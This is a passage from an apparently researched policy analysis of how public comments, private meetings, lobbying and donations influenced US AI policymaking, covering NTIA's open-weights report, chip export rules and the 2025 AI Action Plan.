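NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them or actively promoting openness, and chose monitoring. It concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out in the future. The advocacy group Public Knowledge's summary mentioned the lack of evidence for restrictions but left out that NTIA had not ruled them out. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) also welcomed the result.

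NTIA gave safety groups a plan for acting later, proposing that the government identify specific risks, set a threshold for each and prepare a response. In one of NTIA's examples, if someone with a specialised master's degree could use a language model to make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. But NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks, and its report was advisory, so it could not provide the money or staff.

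After its consultation on open-weight models, NTIA recommended that the government encourage outside audits of the most advanced closed models, and require them where it had the authority, because those models' abilities suggest what open models will soon be able to do. Of NTIA's recommendations, this was the most likely to burden a company, and it would have burdened OpenAI more than Meta.

### Did officials ignore the comments?

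Susan Aaronson, who studies AI governance at George Washington University, concluded that commenting to NTIA was like talking to a brick wall. Her team listed the respondents and grouped them by how they described themselves. She then searched NTIA's speeches and report for signs that it had used their comments. Using a scale of public participation that runs from informing people to letting them decide, she found that NTIA informed and consulted the public but did little more.

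NTIA discussed the comments in its report, so Aaronson's strongest claim, that the agency "did not respond to the comments it received" and included no details about them, is wrong as written. NTIA said its findings rested "in large part on this feedback". In the main text it reported that commenters generally agreed on the marginal-risk test, and that some thought the First Amendment protected the publication of weights. It also quoted 17 commenters on marginal risk in a single endnote.

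NTIA's report has no section on who commented, how many people held each view, or how the comments changed the agency's position. Its accountability report four months earlier, Goodman (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, came closer to this, with a section on commenter agreement. All 17 commenters cited in the marginal-risk note are organisations or groups of experts, although individuals wrote three quarters of the comments. NTIA quoted a few individuals elsewhere, such as the risk researcher Anthony Barrett.

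Aaronson also tried to ask NTIA staff why they had not summarised the comments, but they cancelled the interview. She found only one speech in which Davidson described what the agency had learned. He told a Washington think tank on March 21, 2024 that NTIA had already learned the importance of marginal risk. The comment period was open for another six days, and Databricks filed on the last day, so he may have been drawing on meetings, published research or early comments. Academics had also published a paper on the idea, which NTIA cites repeatedly. The comments may have strengthened the case for the test, but NTIA would quite possibly have used it anyway.

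If anything, NTIA's conclusion matched what most commenters wanted, but the comments differed greatly from the results of a public opinion poll. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 23 percent supported open-sourcing powerful AI models and 47 percent opposed it. The poll question mentioned biological weapons as well as the benefits of wider access, which may have affected the answers.

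### Australia and Colombia

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) applied the same method to an Australian consultation on responsible AI and a Colombian one on a national AI roadmap. The table compares their respondents with those in NTIA's two requests, as percentages of the comments analysed. The figures for the first NTIA request are Imbue's.

| Respondents | US, accountability (2023) | US, open weights (2024) | Australia (2023) | Colombia (2024) |
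|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 87 | 74 | 36 | 1 |
| Firms | 4 | 9 | 24 | 25 |
| Trade associations | 2 | 3 | 7 | – |
| Universities and research groups | 2 | 8 | 15 | 58 |
| Non-profits | 5 | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Government bodies | Under 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Comments analysed | 1,450 | 326 | 447 | 73 |

The categories are not perfectly comparable. Colombia's form asked people which sector they worked in, so someone who would count as an individual in the United States may be counted under universities in Colombia.

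Colombia gave people nine days to comment and six days later published its final roadmap, which kept the draft's structure and content. The ministry told the researchers that it had analysed the comments and used them to refine the document. Australia allowed nine weeks, held a virtual town hall and roundtables, and received 510 submissions, 447 of them public. In its interim response, the government summarised the feedback and matched people's concerns to measures, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards.

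Aaronson and Moreno nonetheless conclude that none of the three governments was responsive, because none really changed its policy after reading the comments. On their own evidence, that seems too harsh on Australia, which set up a new body and linked it to particular submissions. A government might also read every comment carefully and still keep its policy. The comparison does show that NTIA could have explained itself better with little extra effort, since Australia also had no binding rule to defend and told people what it had done with their advice.

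### The proposal that developers report to the government

Biden's order also led to a proposal for a binding rule. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed requiring companies to report every quarter if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies with very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The bureau would have asked them about their safety tests and how they protected their weights from theft. It expected the rule to cover 15 companies at most.

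The bureau asked for comments on how often companies should report, how it should store their confidential information and where to set the reporting thresholds. Leading developers had already promised the White House in 2023 that they would share information about risks, and the rule would have made this mandatory. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies. Critics, including Republicans in Congress, doubted that the law covered routine surveys of software developers.

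Commenters on this rule had unusual leverage in principle. The Defense Production Act exempts rules issued under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, but it requires a comment period of at least 30 days and written responses to the comments when the agency issues a final rule. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule, so the agency never had to respond. President Trump revoked the underlying order on January 20, 2025.

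### The rule on exporting chips and weights

In the Biden administration's last week, the Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 allies would have had nearly unrestricted access to them. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes would have remained largely shut out, and everyone else would have faced limits on quantity. Exporters would also have needed a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not weights already published. That exemption fits the conclusion that NTIA, another part of the department, had reached six months earlier.

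The Commerce Department issued this as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency takes public comments. Companies had about four months before most requirements applied. Export control law exempts such rules from notice and comment, so the department did not have to respond to the comments it received.

The companies split over the rule. Nvidia, whose chips it would have kept out of many markets, attacked it as misguided. Microsoft, which was building data centres around the world, asked the new administration to lift the quantity limits on friendly countries such as India and Switzerland. Anthropic, which buys chips in large numbers and competes with foreign developers, supported the rule. It asked Commerce to lower the number of chips that buyers in the middle group could get without a licence, and to spend more on enforcement. Nvidia publicly ridiculed Anthropic's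 account of how smugglers moved chips.

On May 13, 2025, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. It made this decision before comments closed on May 15, the day most of the requirements would have taken effect. Also on May 13, while Trump was visiting Saudi Arabia, Nvidia announced a large sale of chips to a Saudi company. Nvidia got the outcome it wanted, but the change of government and the administration's trade plans explain it better than the comments do.

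### AI agents in 2026

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information on the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. One concern was that an attacker could hide instructions in a web page or email and an agent would follow them. In February, before the March 9 comment deadline, the center announced an initiative to develop standards for agents. The comments could still affect what those standards contain, but they can't explain the decision to write them. NIST does not regulate AI developers, so they would be free to ignore the standards.

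### Why it matters that so few of these proceedings could bind anyone

| Proceeding | Form | Duty to answer comments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accountability, 2023 | Request for comment | None | Report with recommendations |
| Open weights, 2024 | Request for comment | None | Report to the president |
| Reporting by developers, 2024 | Proposed rule | Only with a final rule | Not finished before the order behind it was revoked |
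| Exports of chips and weights, 2025 | Interim final rule | None | Rescinded before most of it applied |
| Security of AI agents, 2026 | Request for information | None | Work on voluntary standards |

The law would have required an agency to answer comments in writing in only one of these proceedings, which never reached a final rule. The only rule that took legal effect was issued before the public could comment on it. Because none of these proceedings produced both a proposed and a final text, researchers cannot compare the two as Judge-Lord and Du et al. did for other rules.

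Commenters also could not threaten to sue, so NTIA could lawfully have left awkward evidence out of its reports. It still had good reason to engage with comments, because a report that overlooked well-known experts would have persuaded few people in the White House.

Asking questions before writing rules has some advantages. In early 2024 officials did not know how fast open models were catching up with closed ones, and commenters' estimates differed widely. NTIA could acknowledge this uncertainty and recommend that the government measure the gap, without having to defend a number in court. It could also recommend audits of closed models at the end of a consultation about open ones. A final rule that added a similar duty might have failed the logical outgrowth test.

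NTIA's recommendations were only advice. They needed Congress, another agency or the next president to act on them, and the next president revoked the order that had commissioned the open-weights report. The need for further action affected commenters unequally. Databricks wanted the government to leave open weights alone, and it got that as long as nobody acted. The groups that wanted mandatory audits or enforceable standards needed officials to write a rule, finish it before an election and defend it in court.

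## Did the 2025 AI Action Plan follow the comments the White House asked for?

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed the comments only in part. It gave companies much of what they had requested on energy permits, open models and model testing. It contains nothing on copyright, the subject of nearly every comment from an individual. But President Trump had set the plan's purpose before his staff invited comments, and most of the close matches between the plan and the comments have at least one likely cause other than the comments.

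### What the White House asked for and received

Three days after taking office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order also called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told officials to find and undo anything done under President Biden's AI order that hindered the new policy. It did not mention state laws, copyright, exports, open models, model testing or energy.

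On February 6, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for ideas in the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). The notice listed about twenty topics, including data centres, export controls and intellectual property, and limited comments to 15 pages, due by March 15. OSTP promised to take the comments "into consideration". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, told commenters in a guide with the same title that they were entitled to a "reasoned response", but a request for information gives them no such right.

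Every commenter also had to include a sentence allowing the government to reuse their text "without attribution". OSTP could therefore have copied a paragraph from a company's letter into the plan without crediting the company. Researchers studying ordinary rules can at least start with the commenters an agency cites.

The government published 10,068 responses on April 24. *Comments Received in Response to*, NITRD's official page for them, says that staff had removed duplicate and irrelevant submissions, but not how many. A mass campaign of identical letters would therefore leave little trace in the published record.

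Individuals sent 9,313 of the published responses, or about 93 percent, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a technology policy think tank. IFP found that about 95 percent of these, or roughly 8,800, concerned AI and copyright, and many of those were about artists. More than 90 percent of the individuals' responses were very short, negative and without a substantive proposal. About 40 percent were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, although the notice had required names. Some comments were more than 40,000 words long, too long to fit in 15 pages, according to Meyers's Microsoft blog post *From Individual Voices to Collective Insight* (2025).

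When the White House announced the release, OSTP director Michael Kratsios said the number of comments reflected "the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI". The announcement listed chip manufacturing, supply chains, model development, workforce training and scientific research among the topics people wrote about, but left out copyright.

### Four studies of the same responses

IFP used a language model to extract 4,784 recommendations from the responses and sort them into 20 topics. For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 responses closely and used a language model to classify the whole set. Both analyses came out before the plan, so they describe only what people asked for.

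Two later studies compared the comments with the plan. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, looked at 755 comments from organisations. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used topic modelling, in which software groups words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic.

| Study | What it examined | How it sorted the comments | Main result |
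|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, April 2025 | All responses, with most attention to 721 from organisations | Recommendations grouped by topic | Standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property came up most |
| Carvão and colleagues, June 2025 | 45 read closely; 9,583 classified by software | Six "worldviews", up to two per comment | Industry wanted speed and one national set of rules; civil society wanted rights and accountability |
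| IAPP, 2025 | 755 organisations' comments and the plan | Analysts' judgement | Training and infrastructure matched; copyright, privacy law and limits on high-risk uses were missing |
| Karakanta and colleagues, May 2026 | Cleaned text of the responses, and the plan | Topics and word frequencies | Plan mostly reflected private-sector concerns; individuals' concerns were less represented |

IFP describes its 721 submissions as the ones most likely to contain substantive ideas, but it selected them by whether an organisation had sent them. If just over 90 percent of the individuals' responses were short, negative and insubstantial, as many as 900 were not, more than the number from organisations. Some of those might be long complaints, but others might be workable proposals from engineers or teachers. IFP also counted 755 responses that did not come from individuals, and doesn't explain why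 34 of them are missing from the 721.

The Harvard study's categories are a bigger problem. Its "civil society" group contains individuals, universities, state governments, trade associations and companies outside the technology industry, including JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. By IFP's count, more than nine in ten of the comments in that group must have come from individuals. But Carvão and colleagues base their description of civil society's views mainly on comments they read closely from organisations such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Those organisations wrote about bias audits and government surveillance, while most of the individuals wrote about copyright.

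The instructions to the language model also conflict. They list "compete with China" as a typical phrase of an "accelerationist", who wants fast development and little regulation, but tell the model to label comments about American leadership in international competition as coming from a "national security hawk". Many companies wrote about that subject because OSTP had asked how to keep America dominant. The researchers found that two language models chose the same worldview about 85 percent of the time, but two models given the same confusing instructions can agree and both be wrong. They corrected a few errors by hand and don't report how often the labels matched a human reader's.

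Topic modelling avoids fixed categories but can't tell which side a commenter is on. For example, Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports, while the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the controls were hurting American firms without meaningfully slowing China. A plan with a section on export controls would look close to both letters. The plan might also resemble the companies' letters because the plan and the letters both followed OSTP's own list of topics. The list can't fully explain the resemblance, though, since it included intellectual property, which the plan left out.

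The IAPP analysts did consider what commenters wanted, but some of their judgements look wrong. They listed the plan's measures against state AI laws among the ideas that departed from the comments. Yet Google, Meta, OpenAI and several investment firms had all asked for federal law to override state rules, and an IAPP article from March 2025 presented this as one of the main themes of the submissions. The analysts also thought the plan went further than commenters on relaxing environmental rules for data centres, although OpenAI had specifically requested this. They may have meant that few of the 755 organisations raised these points, but they gave no counts and should have. The IAPP had itself sent a comment.

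Despite these problems, the studies agree that individuals and organisations wrote about different things. Both comparisons with the plan found it closer to what organisations, especially companies, had written. The studies are unlikely to share the same mistake because their methods are so different, but all four depend on comments that officials had already filtered.

### Were the responses a representative sample?

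The responses are not representative of the public, although Carvão and colleagues write that their volume "offers a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". A sample is representative if everyone had a known chance of being in it, or if researchers can correct for how it differs from the population. These commenters chose to take part, and a larger number of volunteers doesn't fix that.

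Copyright could account for 95 percent of the individuals' responses even if only one American adult in ten considered it the most important question about AI. Those people would have to be about 170 times as likely to write in as everyone else, which is quite possible when hardly anyone comments. The 9,313 responses represent about one adult in 28,000, and a link to the notice in a few busy forums for illustrators could produce thousands of them. The responses are good evidence that many artists were angry enough to write to the White House, but they can't show what share of the country agreed.

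The researchers then discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague, which made the set less representative. Among their examples, one commenter asked the government to bring data centres to Utah, and another began, "AI has no place in the future of America". These responses are of little use to someone drafting a policy, but they do express opinions about AI.

The paper's abstract makes the more modest claim that the responses show what "stakeholders" expected. This is more reasonable for the large companies, most of which submitted detailed positions, although Tesla sent nothing.

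### Six requests and what the plan did

The table lists one specific request on each of six subjects. OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic (2025) published their letters in full. Carvão and colleagues quote Google's and Meta's. Just Security, a law and policy site, quotes the News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 news publishers.

| Subject | Request | July 2025 plan | What else could explain the result |
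|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Google: support federal law overriding state rules on frontier models | No override; agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding | Congress had just debated a ban on state AI laws |
| Copyright | News/Media Alliance: encourage AI developers to work with publishers instead of using their material without consent | Nothing | Courts were already hearing the main cases |
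| Export controls | Anthropic: restrict Nvidia's H20 chip and fund enforcement | Stronger enforcement, including checks on where chips are; nothing on the H20 | Controls dated from Trump's first term |
| Open models | Meta: promote open models and do not restrict exports of their weights | Encourages them, with no restriction | NTIA's 2024 advice; competition from China |
| Model testing | Anthropic: keep the AI Safety Institute and build government tests | Government tests of frontier models, in partnership with developers | Officials' own security concerns |
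| Energy permits | OpenAI: exempt AI infrastructure from some environmental reviews | New exemptions and faster permits | Trump's energy orders of January 2025 |

The IAPP notes that the plan has no legal force, although the president signed three binding executive orders alongside it, on data centre permits, AI exports and "woke AI".

### Matches that January had already settled

The last of those instructions is the easiest to trace. It came from the January order, which attacked "engineered social agendas", and not from the comments. Few organisations raised political bias in AI models as a priority, according to the IAPP, but the plan made it one. The plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework, which many commenters had praised and asked the government to keep or extend.

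The order does not mention energy, but Trump had declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, and Anthropic's letter praised that "Day 1 priority" before asking for faster permits. The direction was therefore already settled, and the comments could at most have affected the method. OpenAI proposed "categorical exclusions", which let whole classes of project skip a full environmental review, and the plan recommends them for data centres. Federal agencies have used such exclusions for decades, though, so this match is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the plan. Anthropic's most distinctive idea, a national target of 50 extra gigawatts of power for AI by 2027, would have been much easier to trace to its letter, but the plan doesn't include it.

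Shared wording is also poor evidence that the plan followed a comment, because both may draw on the administration's earlier statements. OpenAI opened its letter with the order's sentence on American dominance and repeated a phrase from Vice President Vance's February speech in Paris. The plan draws on the same speech. A program that measures similarity between the letter and the plan would count this overlap as agreement.

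### Matches that comments might explain

The comments may have influenced the plan most on model testing. Biden's administration had set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models. The January order told officials to review everything done under Biden's AI order, so the institute could easily have closed. Anthropic, the Center for Data Innovation and others asked the government to keep it. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as part of a "single, efficient 'front door'" for AI companies. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and described it as industry's main point of contact in government. The plan then assigned it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

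This is better evidence than the energy match because the January order would have led people to expect a different result, and because the new role resembles one a commenter had described. It still isn't proof, since the same companies had agreements with the institute and could make their case to officials directly, and security agencies had their own reasons to want the tests. The plan gives companies government expertise, as Anthropic proposed, but it leaves out Anthropic's proposal to make testing compulsory if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks.

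Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* reported that the January order didn't mention open models, while the plan had a section encouraging them. Meta had asked for this, but so had IBM and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT). NTIA had already advised against restrictions in 2024, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's open model in January 2025 gave officials a reason to promote American ones. Anthropic had wanted export limits on certain model weights but didn't get them. Only 156 of the 4,784 recommendations in IFP's database concerned open-source AI, so the number of requests on a subject doesn't explain how much space it got in the plan.

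Anthropic asked the government to restrict exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China. The government did so in April 2025, a month after Anthropic's letter, but in July, about a week before the plan, it agreed to let sales resume. OpenAI asked to keep the three-tier system for countries in Biden's chip export rule, with changes, but Commerce abandoned that rule in May. The plan did recommend using location features to check that chips had not reached countries of concern, and cooperating more with intelligence agencies. IFP's database contains requests for both. The recommendations are specific enough to suggest that someone with technical knowledge proposed them, but officials could also have found the chip location idea in a bill that members of Congress introduced in May.

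Many industry commenters asked the federal government to override state AI laws, but they got only part of what they wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that overriding those laws would take an act of Congress. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in May, and the Senate removed it from the bill in early July, according to Construction Dive, a trade news site. Three weeks later, the plan instead asked the Office of Management and Budget to work with agencies so that they would consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, as Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and 'ideological bias'* (2025) reported. The plan also asked the Federal Communications Commission to assess whether state AI rules interfered with the commission's work.

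Companies' comments may have contributed to this, but the administration had other reasons to act, including the failure of the ban. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, an adviser at OSTP, as the main staff drafter. Ball co-wrote an article on how state AI regulations threaten innovation in early April, three weeks before the government published the comments, so he didn't need companies to give him that view.

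After the release, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its response to OSTP. That is a fair description of how the plan took up the company's comments, though a company also has good reason to present a government plan as agreeing with it. Anthropic added that it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards.

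### Copyright, civil rights and labour

The plan's silence on copyright favored AI developers, who could keep training models while the lawsuits continued. OpenAI and Google wanted the government to defend "fair use", the legal doctrine under which they say they may train models on copyrighted work without permission. The News/Media Alliance wanted developers to reach agreements with publishers, and warned that the damage might become irreversible before the courts ruled. The plan also did not address the comments of roughly 8,800 individuals. Developers got further support from Trump, who argued at the event where he announced the plan that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it held back innovation, according to the IAPP.

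Civil rights groups did no better. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for legally enforceable bias audits and assessments of AI systems' effects on people. The plan includes neither, and the changes to NIST's framework ran counter to that request. In IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, Samir Jain of CDT welcomed the support for open models, testing and security but called the plan "unbalanced". CDT got some of what it wanted, mostly where technology companies wanted the same thing.

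The studies contain much less about what unions asked for. Carvão and colleagues chose associations that mainly represent companies, so their 45 close readings include no union. The IAPP comparison doesn't describe any union's request either. It counts AI training for workers as a request the plan met, and cites Carnegie Mellon University, Amazon and Google as having asked for it. Employers support training more readily than other labour policies, but it would not give a warehouse worker any way to contest a decision made by software, which unions had sought in California.

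The plan also told OSTP to open another request for information, this time asking businesses and the public which federal regulations hold back AI. OpenAI (2025) wrote to OSTP again in October, welcoming the plan and making more recommendations. Like NHTSA's 2018 request on driverless cars, the new question suited people who wanted fewer rules.

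## How much influence never appears in the docket?

Much influence probably never appears in the docket, though nobody can measure how much. A docket mainly records what people wrote after an agency published its plans, and officials may have been talking to companies for years by then. Companies and other groups can also petition for a change, sue and negotiate a settlement, give money to politicians, or meet the White House staff who review rules. The few studies that compare private contacts with written comments suggest that early conversations matter at least as much. But these studies are observational, and agencies choose whom they talk to, so the conversations may not have caused the outcomes.

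### What each channel leaves behind

| Channel | What the public can usually find | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Talks before a proposal | Nothing, unless someone chooses to disclose them | Who spoke to whom, and about what |
| Private meetings after a proposal | A memo in the docket, at many agencies | Details the memo's author left out |
| White House review meetings | Names, dates and any documents handed over | What people said |
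| Petitions and exemption requests | The request, and often the decision | Conversations before and after filing |
| Settlement talks after a lawsuit | The settlement, if there is a formal one | The negotiation |
| Lobbying disclosures | Spending, bills and agencies | The officials contacted and the position taken |
| Campaign donations | Donor, recipient and amount | Any link to a policy |

The gap in the first row has a legal basis. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court said that agencies generally need not put on file what they receive before publishing a proposal. After publication, officials working on the rule should avoid private contacts or record them. The Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA and the truck and rail regulators, requires a summary of such contacts in the docket. A group can still put its earlier letters on the record by attaching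 them to a comment, and will do so when that suits it.

Sometimes a news report is the main record of contact outside the docket. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reported that 24 companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, had met the energy secretary and OSTP's director to discuss an order on using AI in government science.

### Before the proposal

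*Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), a study of 90 toxic air emission standards, counted 84 industry contacts with EPA per rule. Public-interest groups averaged 0.7, a ratio of about 120 to 1. A review on the legal site Jotwell puts the ratio at 170 to 1, but the groups were almost absent by either figure. The review also says this stage lasted nearly four years on average.

Missing those years can also weaken a group's later comments. A firm that has already discussed the main approach with officials can use its comments to seek changes to details, which the agency can make at once. A group that missed those discussions may object to the approach itself, and the agency may find it quicker to refuse and risk a lawsuit than to start again with a new proposal.

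Counting contacts shows who had access but not whether it changed anything. Yackee (2011), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, tried to measure the effect of ex parte (off the public record) contacts on 19 rules at seven transport agencies, including NHTSA and FMCSA. All 19 began with an advance notice. Yackee's team telephoned people who had commented on those notices and asked the 133 who agreed to take part whether they had also communicated with officials outside their written comment. Coders then checked whether the agency had moved towards more or less regulation by the time it published a proposal or abandoned the rule, and whether that was the direction the commenter wanted.

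About 39 percent of those who answered the question said they had been in private contact with officials. The estimated chance of the outcome going in the direction they wanted was 82 percent for them and 58 percent for everyone else, after adjusting for White House review and for whether Congress had required the advance notice. Whether people thought their written comment had influenced the agency made no reliable difference to that chance.

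The gap was larger, 41 points instead of 18, for rules that the agency later withdrew. That would fit the idea that private lobbying works best at stopping rules, but Yackee calls the result suggestive, which is about right given that the estimate comes from 41 people and seven rules.

Like some of the comment research, the study scores only the direction of change, so it can attribute influence to people whose phone calls made no difference. Officials may also prefer to call people they already agree with. And because the sample came from the comment files, it excluded anyone who talked to officials but never submitted a comment.

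State and federal government bodies, mostly state transport departments, accounted for 39 percent of the people with private contacts, businesses for 31 percent, and everyone else, including unions and public-interest groups, for another 31 percent. Businesses rated their own contacts as the least influential of the three. Transport agencies work closely with the states on roads and bridges, so these findings may be a poor guide to an agency dealing with a handful of AI companies.

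### Meetings against comments

*Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober, 2020) compared the two channels more directly, using the share prices of firms affected by the Federal Reserve's rules after the 2008 financial crisis. The Fed published logs of its meetings, so Libgober could see which firms had met its staff before a proposal and which had only commented. If a rule is better for a firm than investors expected, the firm's shares should rise relative to the market within minutes or hours of the announcement.

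Firms that had met with the Fed before a proposal gained tens of billions of dollars in total when it came out. They also gained more than their most similar competitors that had not met with the Fed, though by a smaller amount. Firms that had commented gained when the final rule came out, but their closest competitors that had not commented gained almost as much.

Libgober's explanation is that meetings reach senior officials while they still have choices to make, and comments arrive after most of those choices are gone. That fits the legal limits on changing a proposal. But the two tests are not quite alike, because investors usually learn more from a proposal than from the final rule, which tends to resemble it. Share prices would therefore react less at the later stage even if comments worked well. Firms that seek meetings may also be those with the most to gain from a rule anyway. Libgober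 considers it plausible, but more speculative, that meeting the regulator caused the firms' large gains.

The same test would be hard to run on AI rules, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares during most of the proceedings described above, and agencies do not have to keep logs like the Fed's.

### At the White House review office

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews significant rules before agencies can issue them. Outside groups may ask to meet OIRA's staff. Critics in the 1980s complained that these meetings were a secret route for business lobbying, and in 1993 President Clinton ordered OIRA to log them and make written submissions public.

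Industry has used meetings with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) far more than public-interest groups have. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that 65 percent of participants in the meetings it studied represented regulated industries and 12 percent represented public-interest groups. Rules discussed in a meeting were 29 percent more likely to change.

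Controversial rules may simply attract both meetings and changes. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, used better data. They looked at more than 1,500 final rules that OIRA reviewed between 2005 and mid-2011, and found that groups had lobbied the office on only 126. Where they could, they compared the text the agency sent to OIRA with the published text, and found that 18 percent had changed on average.

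Each additional group that lobbied was associated with about 0.6 percentage points more change, and each additional meeting attended only by industry with 2.3 points more. Meetings attended only by public-interest groups showed no similar effect, but The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020) notes that these groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases.

This is fairly good evidence that something happens at OIRA after the comment period, but it leaves two gaps. First, the software measured how much text changed, not in whose favour, so a rule could have moved away from what the lobbyists wanted and still have raised the score. The researchers also reread the changes and weighted them by importance, with much the same result. Second, the main analysis of text changes used only rules that someone had lobbied on, so the figures compare heavily lobbied rules with lightly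 lobbied ones. Two earlier studies, which relied on OIRA's own crude record of whether a rule changed, found little sign that lobbying was the cause.

### Petitions and settlements

Anyone may petition an agency to make, change or repeal a rule. The petition is usually public, but the agency can grant it and begin work before it hears from anyone else. *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda* (Walters, 2019) gives the example of the Obama administration's rule on coal ash from power stations. After President Trump took office in 2017, a group of utilities petitioned EPA to reconsider parts of the rule. Four months later EPA granted the petition and said it would ask a court to pause the litigation over the rule.

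An exemption request starts with one company's problem instead of a general rule. If the request fails, the company can ask again, as Aurora did over warning triangles.

After an agency issues a final rule, a company can sue and then negotiate privately with the agency's lawyers, and the law protects those talks from disclosure. *Rulemaking in the Shade* cites work by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese on an EPA rule about wood preservatives. Only three of the 267 individuals and groups that had commented on the rule took part in the lawsuit. Two environmental groups had won changes during the comment period but did not join the litigation, and the court process then undercut those changes. Studies that stop at the final rule would count those groups as successful.

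### What the money records show

Lobbyists must report to Congress how much their clients spend and what they lobby on. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Dinesh, adds up the figures from 2020 to August 2025 for eight companies.

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2020 to August 2025 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Meta | 90.9 |
| Amazon | 84.5 |
| Google | 58.2 |
| Microsoft | 44.2 |
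| Palantir | 17.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.6 |
| Nvidia | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 1.4 |

These totals cover everything the companies lobbied on, from taxes to privacy. Dinesh estimates that only about a fifth of the bills on their 2024 reports concerned AI, counting a bill only if its title mentioned AI, algorithms or deepfakes. That method would miss an AI provision inside a defence or budget bill. Palantir scored zero because it lobbied on defence and foreign policy bills, although it sells AI software to the military.

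The paper also wrongly assumes that officials had a legal duty to consider comments on the AI Action Plan, and uses that assumption to argue that matches between the plan and company letters were no coincidence.

Lobbying spending did not closely match results. Meta spent about 65 times as much as Anthropic, but the plan recommended tougher enforcement of chip export controls, which Anthropic had asked for.

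Political donations can far exceed a lobbying budget. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That is nearly ten times what OpenAI had reported spending on federal lobbying in more than five years. The donation record cannot show whether the money affected any decision about AI.

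### How insiders describe the AI companies' methods

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for general-purpose AI.

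| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: private meetings, dinners, briefings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
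| Information overload | 1 |

Overload, the tactic closest to what Wendy Wagner calls information capture, came up in only one interview, where the example was companies' comments on NIST's voluntary risk framework. Very little of what the interviewees worried about would therefore appear in a comment file. One example of agenda-setting was the claim that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China. If officials believe that when they draft their questions, commenters will answer questions that the companies helped shape.

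Wei and colleagues add that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. Where that is true, a company's published comment may not accurately reflect what it asked for.

The number of interviewees who mentioned a form of influence does not measure its effect. The list may have prompted people to mention things they would not have thought of, and none of them worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviews also date from early 2024, which is a long time ago in AI policy. But the interviewees were not simply hostile to industry, since most did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three talked about companies using rules to keep out competitors, the version of capture that critics of AI regulation often describe.

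### Rules without a comment stage

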